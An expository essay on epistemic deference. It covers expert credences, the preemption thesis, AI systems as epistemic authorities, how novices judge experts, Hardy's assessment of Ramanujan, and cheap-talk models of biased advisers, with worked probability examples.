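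The hearer should still prefer the forecaster's credences to an unaided estimate of 50% for any bet on rain. If a bet is worth accepting only when the chance of rain is above 55%, the hearer alone would turn it down every day. The forecaster would accept it whenever she said 60% or 100%, and it rains on two-thirds of those days. If it rained on only a fifth of her 60% days, it would rain on 47% of the days she accepted the bet, and the hearer should no longer let her decide.

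The hearer can do even better by listening to the speaker's forecast and correcting it. Neither the expert rule nor preemption, the view that an authority's belief should replace the hearer's own reasons, allows for this correction.

This difference between trusting and copying disappears if the hearer trusts the forecaster about everything and she is certain of her own credences. On days when she says 60%, she would then also give 60% to the claim "it will rain, and I put the chance at 60%", and the hearer would know that was too high. Trust in her about rain doesn't extend to such claims about her own forecasts.

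Dorst and colleagues prove that local total trust is equivalent to expecting the expert to be more accurate on the question. They conjecture that it is also equivalent to being willing to let the expert make any decision that depends only on that question, but they have proved only that this willingness implies total trust.

### Deferring to two experts at once

A hearer may trust two forecasters who disagree. In *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, Gallow considers someone who wants to adopt Al's forecast if they hear only Al's, Bert's if they hear only Bert's, and a weighted average if they hear both. Gallow proves that nobody with coherent credences can follow all three policies with fixed weights unless they are certain that Al and Bert will agree.

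Suppose two forecasters, Al and Bert, each put the chance of rain at either 1/3 or 2/3. If both say 1/3, any average of their forecasts is 1/3. The hearer's credence in rain must be 1/3 across all the days when Al says 1/3, so it must also be 1/3 on the days when Al says 1/3 and Bert says 2/3. The same argument starting from Bert's forecasts of 2/3 shows that the hearer's credence on those days must be 2/3. The hearer can avoid this contradiction only by giving such days zero probability.

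Gallow suggests two ways out. The hearer could rank the forecasters, always follow Al, and treat Bert's forecast only as a clue to Al's. Or the hearer could defer to neither of them alone. In one of Gallow's examples, the hearer takes a simple average of the two forecasts. If the hearer learns only one forecast, and it is 1/3, they settle on 5/12, because the other forecaster might say 2/3. Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in *How to serve two epistemic masters*, find it odd that whether a hearer can trust one expert should depend on what the other is like.

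Another solution is possible if the experts have different evidence, because their agreement can then justify more confidence than either has alone, as Schwarz notes in *How to serve two epistemic masters*. Suppose the hearer initially gives rain a 50% chance, and Al and Bert have evidence that is independent given whether it rains. If both say 2/3, Bayes' rule gives 80%. If one says 2/3 and the other 1/3, it gives 50%. This hearer can still defer fully to either forecaster alone. With independent evidence, the hearer should move away from a figure on which both experts agree, though Gallow finds this implausible. It is less clear that Al and Bert actually have independent evidence, since they discuss their forecasts before announcing them.

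Letting the weights vary may not help if the hearer stays at any figure the experts agree on. Weatherson reports a theorem by Snow Zhang about a hearer who also ends up strictly between the two forecasts when they differ. Such a hearer cannot defer to both experts if they can give only finitely many different figures. The reason is easiest to see with the lowest figure either can give, say 1%. When Al says 1%, Bert can't say anything lower. If he might say something higher, the hearer's average credence on days when Al says 1% is above 1%, which breaks the rule for deferring to Al.

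With infinitely many possible figures, there may be no lowest one. Weatherson uses this to build a case in which a hearer defers fully to each of two experts and still ends up with a probability between theirs. The question is whether the sum of three independent, normally distributed numbers is positive. One expert knows the first number and the other knows the sum of the first two, but the hearer doesn't know which expert is which. Each expert alone deserves full deference because each knows everything the hearer does and more.

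The two forecasts give the hearer a clue to who knows more, because the better-informed expert tends to be more confident in one direction or the other. If Al says 75% and Bert says 90%, there is about an 86% chance that Bert knows more, and the hearer should settle at about 88%. If Bert says 50% instead, Al probably knows more, and the hearer should settle at about 67%. The weights behind these answers suit this particular arrangement, and Weatherson argued in *Mixing Expert Opinion* (2021) that the right response to disagreeing experts always depends on how their evidence is related. If the two experts could give only finitely many figures, there would be some figure that only the better-informed one could reach, and a hearer who heard it should ignore the other expert.

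## Whether an authority's word should replace one's own reasons

A hearer who follows the expert rule ends up with the expert's credence, whatever the hearer thought before. Philosophers of epistemic authority also ask what should happen to the hearer's own reasons. The hiker has noticed that the shrub's leaves grow in threes. Should that observation still affect the hiker's confidence once the botanist has identified the shrub?

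### Authority and expertise

An epistemic authority is in a substantially better position than a particular hearer to get the truth about a subject. Expertise doesn't depend on the hearer. According to Alvin Goldman, whose definition Jäger quotes, an expert has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a subject than most people, and a substantial number of true ones in total. Most parents are therefore authorities on elementary algebra for their young children without being experts, since they know no more algebra than other adults.

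An expert is not always an authority. Two equally good astronomers are both experts, but neither is an authority for the other. Jäger also considers a definition that requires an authority to be able and willing to help the hearer, which rules out an expert who refuses to answer questions.

### The preemption thesis

In 2012, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued for the preemption thesis, which holds that an authority's belief gives the hearer a reason that replaces the hearer's other reasons on the matter instead of adding to them. She adapted it from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who had proposed it for political authority. A driver who accepts the authority of traffic law stops at a red light because the law requires it, and doesn't weigh the need to hurry against the risk of a fine. Similarly, the hiker would remember the leaves but stop using them to identify the shrub.

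Jäger separates two demands in the thesis, that the hearer adopt the authority's belief and that the hearer hold it only because the authority does. Someone could accept the first and reject the second.

### The track-record argument

Raz and Zagzebski defend preemption with what philosophers call the track-record argument:

1. On questions of a certain kind, the authority is right more often than the hearer.
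2. A hearer who always adopts the authority's answer will be right as often as the authority.
3. A hearer who weighs the authority's answer against other reasons will sometimes reject it, and so will be right less often.
4. The hearer should therefore let the authority's answer replace those other reasons.

Suppose the authority is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions and the hearer about 70%, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, they will agree on 66 and both be right on 63. On the 34 where they disagree, the authority will be right 27 times and the hearer 7. A hearer who kept their own answer in half the disagreements would be right on 80 questions, compared with 90 for one who always followed the authority.

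But a hearer who weighs the two opinions correctly will always side with the authority, because when they disagree, the authority is right with probability 27/34, or about 79%. This hearer therefore also gets 90 questions right, which makes the third premise false. Lackey similarly argues in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* that a hearer could treat the authority's word as evidence strong enough to always outweigh everything else.

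Weighing does change how confident the hearer should be. Someone who has replaced their own reasons will be 90% confident every time. Someone who weighs both opinions will be about 95% confident when they agree and 79% confident when they don't, and both figures will match how often the answer is right. This lowers the average squared error from 0.090 to 0.084. It could also affect a decision, such as whether to have an operation that is worthwhile only if a diagnosis is at least 85% likely to be right. The hearer who defers will always have the operation, while the one who weighs will have it only when the two opinions agree.

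This advantage depends on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that the hearer agrees with the authority 75% of the time, both when the authority is right and when it is wrong. The hearer is still right on 70% of the questions, but the authority is now right 90% of the time whether or not the two agree. The hearer's answer adds no information once the authority's is known, so preemption gives exactly the right confidence. This could happen if the authority already has all the hearer's evidence and is better at judging it.

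In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends preemption by analogy. Someone who sees widgets that look red has a reason to think they are red, but loses it on learning that a red light is shining on them. Grundmann and Jan Constantin think an authority's belief has a similar effect. It shows the layperson that someone better qualified has already evaluated the same evidence, so the layperson should stop relying on their own evaluation. The argument is persuasive when the authority has considered that evidence. But if the layperson's errors are independent of the authority's, the layperson's opinion still carries some information.

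Lackey also suggests that a hearer could be right more often than the authority by following the authority except when certain that the authority is wrong. Sofia Bokros, who compares ways of responding to authorities by their expected accuracy, replies that this works only if the hearer can reliably recognise the authority's mistakes. The other person would then not be an authority for the hearer on the claims where the hearer can do this.

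Suppose the hearer's 70% average comes from being right 95% of the time on a recognisable fifth of the questions and about 64% of the time on the rest. By trusting their own answers on that fifth and deferring on the rest, the hearer would get 91 of 100 questions right instead of 90. Bokros can say that the other person isn't an authority on that fifth, but the hearer still has to compare both records to identify those questions.

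### How large the gap should be

Jäger's requirement that an authority be substantially better makes sense in these terms. In his example of two people who are right 80% and 78% of the time, the better one would be right in only about 53% of their disagreements if their errors were independent. A hearer who adopted the better person's answer with 80% confidence would be far too confident in those cases. If the figures are 99% and 70%, the authority is right in about 98% of disagreements, so the hearer loses little accuracy by ignoring their own opinion.

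A wider gap therefore strengthens the case for preemption, but a layperson who can't follow the expert's vocabulary may only be able to repeat a yes-or-no answer, without knowing what follows from it or what to ask next. Jäger doesn't specify an ideal gap, because it depends on the subject, what the hearer wants to learn and how much is at stake.

### Reasons the authority may not have

Jäger retells a story from when the philosopher Joseph Bocheński was training as a pilot. Bocheński's instructor asked him to plan a long flight. After careful calculation, he decided to pass point A at 9,500 feet and continue to point B. The instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense and told him to fly at 5,500 feet through points C and D instead. When Bocheński asked why, the instructor took off in his own plane without answering, and Bocheński followed.

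Jäger thinks that Bocheński had good reasons that the instructor had probably not considered, and asks why a layperson should assume that an authority has considered everything. If Bocheński could have explained his calculations, the obvious remedy would have been to explain them to the instructor and ask again, as under Elga's guru rule. Bokros accepts that such extra evidence is an exception to the track-record argument, but adds that the hearer must be able to judge how the authority would respond to it. An amateur detective who finds a clue the police have missed may think it incriminates one suspect, when the police know other facts that make it point to someone else.

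Constantin and Grundmann consider a layperson whose own method is at least as good as the authority's. An astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye on a certain evening, but the layperson looks up at a clear sky and can't see it. In their view, the layperson may rely on this observation, because a claim that anyone can check by looking is outside the astronomer's authority.

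Jäger objects that the astronomer would then lose authority over the claim even if the layperson saw the comet, which seems odd because the sighting would confirm the astronomer's prediction. Grundmann's definition of expertise makes this less odd, because it ties expertise to a method. The astronomer is better than the layperson at predicting comets from calculations, and the sighting doesn't change that. But the layperson still needs to combine the prediction with what they saw, especially if the sky was hazy.

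### Whether agreement adds support

Katherine Dormandy points out that hearers often already agree with the authority. If a hearer has a good reason for a belief and then learns that an authority also holds it, the two reasons together should support the belief better than the authority's word alone. If their errors are independent, for example, adding the hearer's own reason could raise the probability that the belief is true from 90% to 95%.

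Defenders of preemption reply that the hearer may be counting the same evidence twice. If the botanist has already taken the leaves into account, the hiker shouldn't treat them as a further reason to think the shrub is poison oak. Jäger objects that a reason is different from the fact that an authority relies on it. But this difference doesn't show that the reason adds anything once the hearer knows what the authority concluded from it.

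Even when two people have the same evidence, their agreement can add support for a conclusion because it makes it less likely that either of them made a mistake. If an accountant and a customer add up the same bill separately and get the same total, both should be more confident in it.

### Absurd advice and corrupt communities

Zagzebski discusses a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. She argues that the patient is more confident that the dose is too high than that the doctor is a reliable guide, so the patient can stop treating the doctor as an authority. Lackey objects that the patient is then just weighing the doctor's word against other evidence. If the patient had really set aside everything they knew about pills, the advice wouldn't even seem absurd.

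Bokros thinks the patient can either defer to the doctor or stop believing that the doctor knows better. A patient might be 99% sure that the doctor knows better but 99.9999% sure that nobody should take so many pills. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning gives a similar answer. If the advice has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, testimony with a likelihood ratio of 99 raises that chance only to about one in 10,000.

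Grundmann proposes a narrower form of preemption, in which the authority's word replaces only reasons that belong to the authority's own subject. A layperson can still notice that an expert has contradicted themselves, or that other experts disagree. Grundmann accepts that this leaves some outrageous-sounding claims that a layperson can't reject, but argues that such claims are sometimes true. For example, most people guess that adding 12 metres to a rope that fits tightly around the equator would leave a gap close to zero, but the rope would stand about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way around.

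Lackey also worries about people who have grown up with bad authorities. Zagzebski lets people treat someone as an authority if they conscientiously judge that believing that person is more likely to lead to the truth than working things out alone. A person raised among white supremacists could make this judgment about the group's leaders, using beliefs the group had taught them. Preemption would then require the person to accept what the leaders say about race and set aside any evidence against it.

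Jäger answers that the leaders aren't authorities if authority requires actually being in a better position to know. This protects the definition, but he admits it doesn't help people who can't tell good authorities from bad ones. Grundmann's checks may not help them either, since the leaders may be consistent and face no disagreement within the community. Lackey's own view has a similar difficulty, because a person who weighs all their evidence may have got nearly all of it from the group.

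### Giving up good grounds

Suppose a student proves a theorem and a professor then confirms that it is true. Under preemption, the student should now believe the theorem only because the professor does. Jäger thinks this is a step backwards when the hearer's original reasons were good. Zagzebski says that the hearer doesn't have to ignore those reasons, but Jäger doubts that people can keep a reason in mind and still think it is good, yet stop using it.

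Replacing one's own reasons with an authority's word can also leave a hearer badly off if the authority turns out to be unreliable. The student could at least return to the proof, but Lackey points out that someone who has relied on an authority for years may never have collected other evidence, because they had no reason to look for it.

Arnon Keren defends preemption by arguing that it is part of trusting someone. On his view, trusting a speaker means not taking precautions against their being wrong, and a hearer who still relies on their own reasons is taking such a precaution. Jäger replies that trust comes in degrees, and that Keren's argument shows only what complete trust would involve, not that complete trust is rational. This reply seems right, since a hearer who knows that an authority is wrong one time in ten has a good reason to take some precautions.

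### Experts as advisers

Lackey instead treats experts as advisers, whose testimony is always evidence to weigh with everything else. This is a form of the total-evidence view, on which a hearer should base beliefs on all the available evidence, including what the authority says. Jurors, for example, often hear experts from both sides, and there would be little point in having a jury if an expert's word replaced the jurors' own reasons.

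An adviser should also be able to answer questions. Lackey imagines Matilda, a cancer specialist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. She knows this only because a competent colleague told her the diagnosis without describing the test results. Matilda's statement is true and reliable, but Lackey thinks it isn't good enough coming from an expert, because Matilda can't explain the diagnosis or respond if the patient challenges it.

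Weighing the evidence helps only if the hearer can do it reasonably well. Lackey acknowledges the appeal of preemption for someone who knows they are bad at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is good at it. If this person weighs the colleague's opinion against their own, the same bias may distort the weighing. They might do better with a policy of taking the colleague's word, even though an unbiased reasoner could learn more by weighing both opinions.

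Bokros reaches a position between the two by asking how sure the hearer is that the other person knows better. In cases where the hearer has no evidence that the other person lacks, she proposes this rule:

new credence = w × other person's credence + (1 − w) × hearer's old credence

Here w is the hearer's credence that the other person is in the better position. If the hiker is at 50% after seeing the leaves, the botanist says 98%, and the hiker is 95% sure that the botanist is in the better position, the hiker should move to about 96%. Only a hearer who was completely sure of this would defer completely. Bokros concludes that the total-evidence view is usually right in principle, but that a layperson listening to a real expert should normally end up very close to the expert's figure.

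If an authority who is right 90% of the time and a hearer who is right 70% of the time agree, and their errors are independent, the probability that their shared answer is right is 95%. The rule can't give that figure because any average of 90% and 70% is at most 90%.

### AI systems as authorities

The same dispute has arisen over AI systems that are more accurate than the professionals who use them. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that some of these systems can be epistemic authorities because they are reliable, even if they have no beliefs. Lange then considers AI preemptionism, the view that a system's output should replace the user's own reasons.

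Lange rejects this view because the usual objections to preemption seem stronger for AI. Users impressed by a system's record may assume it has already considered their reasons when it hasn't. Its errors may also be harder to notice, because it doesn't hesitate or express doubt as a person might. If a doctor adopts a diagnosis from a system that gives no explanation, the doctor gives up one set of reasons without getting another. These points apply better to an image classifier than to a language model, which can state a probability and offer reasons, though its probabilities and reasons aren't always reliable.

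Lange instead proposes a total-evidence view, in which users should normally defer to a system that has proved reliable. They should hold back when the question is outside the area where the system has been validated, when there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, when a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or when they have a reason the system plausibly did not consider. Lange thinks few current systems meet the standard for deference, though some medical imaging systems come close.

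In practice, this is closer to preemption than it sounds, because the user defers when none of the exceptions applies. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and a doctor 70%, with independent errors. The doctor isn't comparably reliable, so the doctor's disagreement need not trigger an exception. But it should lower confidence in the system's answer from 90% to 79%, which might be a good reason to order another test.

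Other philosophers question whether an AI system can be an authority. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. In their view, a person who has learned to use a system well can form a hybrid agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* raises a related problem about testimony. Philosophers usually define testimony as requiring an intention to communicate, which present AI systems probably lack.

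*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) takes the opposite approach and holds that a system's outputs can be justified without understanding or intention if they reliably track the truth. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, also defend the comparison with human experts, which Boisseau had attacked earlier that year. They say the comparison is meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, and need not show that AI is an expert. They also say an AI system may be both a scientific instrument and something like an expert.

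The case against authority is most developed for medicine. Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, argue that doctors get their authority from the scientific method behind their practice. Doctors can help patients understand what counts as a good reason for a diagnosis or treatment. Machine learning finds correlations in data, whereas medicine also investigates causes. They therefore regard medical AI as a useful tool that should remain under the authority of medical practice.

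Kerasidou and Kerasidou also discuss a reply from Alex London, who points out that doctors prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser without knowing why it works. London thinks they can rely on an accurate AI system in the same way, even if they can't explain its results. Kerasidou and Kerasidou answer that medical researchers try to close such gaps, for example through randomised trials, and that accepting something merely because it works is a practical choice with no bearing on whether it is true.

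That answer seems too strong. A randomised trial can show that a drug works long before anyone knows how, and researchers can test a diagnostic system against confirmed diagnoses in a similar way. If the system has been right in 90% of comparable cases, that record is evidence that its next diagnosis is correct, even if nobody can explain how the system reached it. A patient who also wants to know what caused the illness will still need a doctor, or a system that can explain it.

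## How a weaker reasoner can tell whom to believe

A hearer who wants to follow the more reliable person first has to work out who that is. The hiker knew that the botanist had studied poison oak for years, but hearers often know much less about a speaker. The less they understand the subject, the harder it is to tell who is more reliable.

### Trusting by default or for a reason

Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer needs any evidence that a speaker is reliable. *Testimony* (Gelfert, 2018) quotes David Hume, who thought that no kind of reasoning was more common or more useful than reasoning from other people's reports. Reductionists, who follow Hume, say that a hearer must have positive reasons for thinking the speaker reliable, and that those reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. Non-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, say that people may believe what others tell them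 unless they have a reason not to. Reid thought that humans naturally tend to tell the truth, to believe each other, and to sense when someone is untrustworthy.

Some reductionists want evidence that testimony in general is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the objection that nobody has time to check enough history, medicine and biology to establish this. Others want only evidence that the particular speaker is reliable on the subject in question. For example, if a friend often announces new pets, a hearer can check those reports by visiting. But three-year-olds seem to learn from their parents' reports without having checked them in this way.

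Non-reductionism can explain how three-year-olds learn from testimony, but it can also permit gullibility. Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook, apparently written in English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no specific reason to doubt the report, yet believing it would be irrational.

A wide capability gap is a problem for both views. A hearer who can't follow the subject can check few of the speaker's claims and is unlikely to notice the warning signs that are supposed to keep default trust from becoming gullibility. Goldman (2001) adds in *Experts* that default trust doesn't help when two experts contradict each other, because the hearer can't believe both.

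The demand for reasons to trust a particular speaker holds up best, since these reasons needn't involve the subject. Goldman imagines someone in the street stating a sophisticated mathematical theorem. A passer-by who can't judge the theorem can still tell whether the speaker is a nine-year-old or a mathematics professor they know.

In terms of probability, the two sides disagree about how confident a hearer should be in a speaker at the start. Suppose speakers are either experts, who answer 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, or guessers, who answer half of them correctly. A trusting hearer starts out 90% confident that a speaker is an expert, and a wary hearer starts at 10%. If both then see the speaker get ten out of ten answers right, the wary hearer rises to almost 99% and the trusting one to over 99.9%. If they can't check any answers, they stay 80 percentage points apart. The dispute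 therefore matters most in subjects where hearers can check very little.

### Two experts who disagree

Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two rival experts without becoming an expert. The philosopher John Hardwig had described a layperson's trust in experts as blind, because the layperson lacks the experts' reasons. Goldman replies that a novice can have grounds to think one expert's reasons are better, even without knowing what those reasons are. He considers five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the views of other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track records.

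The experts' arguments are the least useful evidence for a novice who can't follow them. The novice can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as some evidence that the first is more expert, and counts quick, smooth replies as weaker evidence. But a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give the same impression without knowing more.

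Counting how many other experts take each side requires no grasp of the arguments, but the novice needs to know how those experts formed their views. Suppose expert X believes a claim and expert Y agrees. Y's agreement adds support only if

P(Y believes it | X believes it, and it is true) > P(Y believes it | X believes it, and it is false)

For example, suppose X's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 9, which takes a novice from 50% to 90%. If Y would agree 80% of the time when X was right but only 40% when X was wrong, Y's agreement doubles the ratio to 18, and the novice should move to about 95%. A guru's followers, who would agree either way, add nothing, however many there are. Lackey thinks that real experts nearly always add something, because they check each other's work at least to some extent. That seems right for most sciences, but a novice still can't work out from it how much each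 extra expert adds.

Credentials are also a form of agreement, since established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts consider the field's basic facts and methods. They are therefore only as reliable as those facts and methods. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes, who found little scientific evidence of real expertise among mental health professionals despite their credentials.

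Signs of bias are often easier for a novice to find. Goldman describes a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies might have chosen more promising drugs to study, so the gap doesn't prove that money distorted the results, but it still gives a novice reason to give less weight to a favourable company study. A bias that affects a whole field is much harder for an outsider to detect.

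Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice can use. A novice can sometimes check an expert's past answers without any expertise, because some questions become easier with time. Few people today could say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the city can look up and see. Similarly, a car owner who can't diagnose an engine problem can tell whether the engine starts after the mechanic has worked on it.

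A success is stronger evidence of expertise when a guesser would be less likely to achieve it. If 1,000 treatments are available and only one works, a guesser has a one in 1,000 chance of picking it. An expert who finds it half the time is 500 times as likely to succeed, so a single cure gives a likelihood ratio of 500 in favor of expertise. With yes-or-no questions, it takes about ten correct answers in a row to distinguish an expert from a guesser as clearly.

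A novice who has verified a few experts in this way can extend some trust to the people they have trained or vouched for. But jurors, as Goldman admits, can't investigate the records of the witnesses in front of them. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that novices who try to choose between experts will reliably end up with better justified beliefs. Worsnip's *Deference to Experts* discusses Michael Huemer's view that laypeople should suspend judgment when experts are widely divided, because a layperson probably can't settle a question that the experts couldn't. This is sensible advice if the novice knows nothing that favours either side, but if one side has a clearly better record, the novice should lean towards it.

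### Subjects where only the competent can recognise competence

In some subjects, outsiders can't judge experts by their results. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a field obvious if ordinary adults can recognise its successes. Aeronautical engineering is obvious because planes rarely crash. Nguyen calls a field subtle if it takes expertise to tell good work from bad, and suggests number theory, particle physics and abstract expressionist painting as examples.

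Outsiders can sometimes judge a field they don't understand by the results of another field that relies on it. Nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and anyone can see that reactors and bombs work. This gives outsiders a reason to trust the physicists, and then to trust the physicists' rankings of each other. Similarly, the encryption that protects online payments relies on number theory. Computers can also now check proofs written in a formal language.

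Nguyen calls a subtle field with no such connection a cognitive island. Morality and aesthetics are the most plausible examples. The philosopher Michael Cholbi concluded that nobody can make use of moral experts, because the only people who can identify them don't need their advice.

Nguyen replies that most people who want advice are partial experts. Someone whose friend always reaches the same moral conclusions as they do, but in moments instead of weeks, might reasonably rely on that friend in an emergency. A student can even have good evidence that an adviser is better than they are, if the adviser keeps raising arguments the student hadn't thought of and the student's old views keep looking naive in retrospect.

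A hearer can identify the better adviser by checking who agrees with them only if the hearer's own judgment is good enough. Suppose a hearer compares two advisers' answers to yes-or-no questions with their own. One adviser is right 90% of the time and the other 40%, and everyone's errors are independent. A hearer who is right 70% of the time will agree with the better adviser on 66% of questions and with the worse one on 46%, and so will choose the better one. A hearer who is right only 30% of the time will agree with the better adviser on 34% of questions and with the worse one on 54%, and so will choose the worse one.

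A racist looking for moral guidance will tend to choose a more committed racist, even if nobody is lazy or dishonest. Nguyen calls the result a runaway echo chamber. People with different starting views will also choose different experts, so they can't settle their disputes by asking an expert.

Judging advisers by agreement can mislead even a fairly reliable hearer if the advisers' errors aren't independent of the hearer's. Suppose a hearer is right 70% of the time. An adviser who makes the same mistakes will always agree with the hearer, and so will look better than an adviser who is right 90% of the time. An adviser who changes the hearer's mind with good arguments is therefore a safer choice than one who always agrees.

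In Bert Baumgaertner's computer models, listening to everyone equally helped hearers only if more confident people were also more likely to be right. Otherwise, it spread whichever beliefs people held most stubbornly.

### Experts by status and experts by reliability

The advice to defer to experts also depends on who counts as one. Worsnip contrasts two definitions. Under the first, an expert is anyone the public treats as one. Such people are easy to find, but some are misinformed, biased or dishonest. Under the second, an expert is someone with a reliable record of being right. These people deserve deference, but it can take expertise to find them.

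Elizabeth Anderson argues that laypeople can easily identify trustworthy climate scientists. Worsnip replies that her criteria depend largely on status, so they won't persuade someone who thinks that scientific institutions favour researchers who believe in climate change.

As a compromise, Worsnip suggests treating people with the status of experts as experts unless there is strong evidence that they are unreliable. This seems a good rule for aeronautical engineering, where outsiders can see that the field as a whole succeeds, and a worse one on a cognitive island, where only experts can recognize other experts. The rule also doesn't help a hearer recognize a capable person who has no such status yet, so the hearer has to test some of what that person says.

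### What a sample of checks can establish

Suppose Alice answers thousands of multiplication questions, and Bob picks 60 of her answers at random and checks them with a calculator. He finds no errors. If 5% of her answers were wrong, the chance of this would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. To find the upper limit on her error rate p at 95% confidence, he solves

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05

and gets about 4.9%. A convenient approximation is to divide 3 by the number of clean checks. Bob would therefore need about 300 clean checks to bring the limit down to 1%, and about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%. If he had found one error among the 60, the limit would have been just under 8%.

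Bob's best guess differs from the upper limit. If he started by treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, he should now put the chance that Alice's next answer is wrong at 1 in 62, or 1.6%. The upper limit is useful if he wants to know how high her error rate could be with little sign of it in the sample.

It is also less reassuring for a long argument than for a single answer. If each step independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, a 20-step argument has only a 36% chance of being entirely correct.

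The calculation assumes that Bob notices every error he checks for. If he notices only half, the limit rises to nearly 10%. Weaker reasoners are likely to miss errors, particularly subtle ones.

A more serious problem is that the limit applies only to the kinds of answers Bob could have picked. If he can check arithmetic but not algebra, 60 correct multiplications put no limit on Alice's error rate in algebra. They may still make it more likely that she is good at algebra, depending on how often the two skills go together. Alice also must not know in advance which answers Bob will check, or she could take more care over those.

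### Hardy and Ramanujan's letter

In January 1913, the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy received a letter from Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras who had no university degree. The letter contained dozens of theorems, almost all without proofs. Hardy was one of the people in the world best qualified to judge them, but he could not judge them all.

In a 1936 lecture, Hardy recalled that he first looked for results he recognised and found a few. He then proved some formulas for integrals, with more trouble than he had expected. Some formulas involving continued fractions (fractions nested inside fractions without end) were unlike anything he had seen, and he could not prove them. He decided they had to be true, because otherwise "no one would have had the imagination to invent them".

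The results that Hardy recognised were weak evidence of Ramanujan's ability, since Ramanujan could have copied them from a book. The results that Hardy had to prove for himself were much stronger evidence, because a difficult integral has countless possible formulas and a guesser would almost never write down a correct one. A few such successes could outweigh a very low prior probability that someone with no credentials was a genius.

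Hardy trusted the continued fractions further than he had checked them, and he turned out to be right. But some of Ramanujan's other claims were wrong. He had greatly overestimated the accuracy of a formula for counting prime numbers, partly because he didn't know the theory of functions of a complex variable, which mathematicians use to study primes. Hardy's success with the integrals showed that Ramanujan was brilliant, but it was weak evidence for the claims about primes. In his reply, Hardy separated the known results from the new ones and asked for proofs.

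Hardy also had to consider whether the letter was a fraud. He concluded that it wasn't, because great mathematicians are "commoner than thieves or humbugs of such incredible skill". He was comparing priors, and the comparison works because a fraud would have needed nearly as much talent as a great mathematician.

### Competent speakers with different interests

In most subjects, a competent person can mislead others quite easily. The philosopher Guerrero points out that a hearer may have no good reason to think an expert sincere and no reason to think the expert insincere. Checking an expert's competence doesn't settle whether the expert is sincere. If Alice lies in one of every thousand answers, Bob's 60 random checks have only about a 6% chance of catching her, and she may lie about the one thing that matters.

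Even if the hearer knows exactly what the speaker wants, a difference in interests limits what the speaker can credibly say. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed this with a model of what economists now call cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and that the hearer can't verify. A standard version, which MIT OpenCourseWare presents in a 2025 lecture, has a sender who knows a number t. The receiver knows only that t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. After hearing a message, the receiver chooses a decision y, and the two suffer these losses:

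receiver's loss = (y − t)²

sender's loss = (y − t − b)²

So the receiver wants y to equal t, while the sender wants it to be higher by a bias b.

Suppose an engineer knows how much a town should spend on flood defences, which could be anything from nothing to $100 million. The mayor wants to spend the right amount, but the engineer always wants to spend $5 million more. The mayor knows about this bias, which is 1/20 of the range. If the mayor believed the engineer's figures, the engineer would add $5 million to them. If the mayor then subtracted $5 million, the engineer would add $10 million, so no exact figure can be credible.

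The engineer can still credibly say "low", "medium" or "high":

| Message | Right amount | What the mayor spends |
|---|---|---|
| Low | up to $13.3 million | $6.7 million |
| Medium | $13.3 million to $46.7 million | $30 million |
| High | above $46.7 million | $73.3 million |

The mayor responds to each message by spending the midpoint of its range. If the right amount is exactly $13.3 million, the engineer would like the mayor to spend $18.3 million. That is $11.7 million away from what the mayor would spend after either "low" or "medium", so the engineer has no preference between the two messages. The engineer prefers "low" if the right amount is a little lower and "medium" if it is a little higher. The preference switches from "medium" to "high" in the same way at $46.7 million. The engineer therefore never gains by lying about the range.

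For this to work, each range has to be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or $20 million. Four ranges would need more than 0 + 20 + 40 + 60 = $120 million in total, so the engineer can use at most three. With a bias of $25 million or more, even two ranges won't fit, and the engineer can't credibly convey anything. Sobel and Crawford proved that in their model the sender always, in effect, reveals only the range that contains the truth.

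Without advice, the mayor would spend $50 million and typically be wrong by about $29 million (root-mean-square error). The three messages reduce that error to about $13 million. But if the mayor let the engineer decide, the spending would always be off by exactly $5 million. When a speaker's bias is small and known, a hearer can do better by handing over the decision than by asking for advice.

Making the engineer more competent wouldn't help, since the engineer in this model already knows the exact answer. The two may also fail to use the three messages. If the mayor ignores everything the engineer says, the engineer has no reason to say anything informative, and then the mayor is right to ignore it. A weaker reasoner may not know the size or even the direction of a speaker's bias.

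### What a hearer can infer from silence

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed in 1981, in which speakers can prove what they say. These speakers can withhold information but can't lie, and a hearer can learn a great deal from their silence.

Suppose every used car has an inspection report with a score from 0 to 100, all scores are equally likely, and the seller can choose whether to show the report. If no sellers showed their reports, buyers would value every car at the average score of 50, so sellers with higher scores would show theirs. The remaining cars would average 25, so sellers with scores above 25 would show theirs too. This continues until only sellers with a score of 0 have nothing to gain by showing their reports. Buyers can therefore assume that a car scored 0 if its seller doesn't show the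 report.

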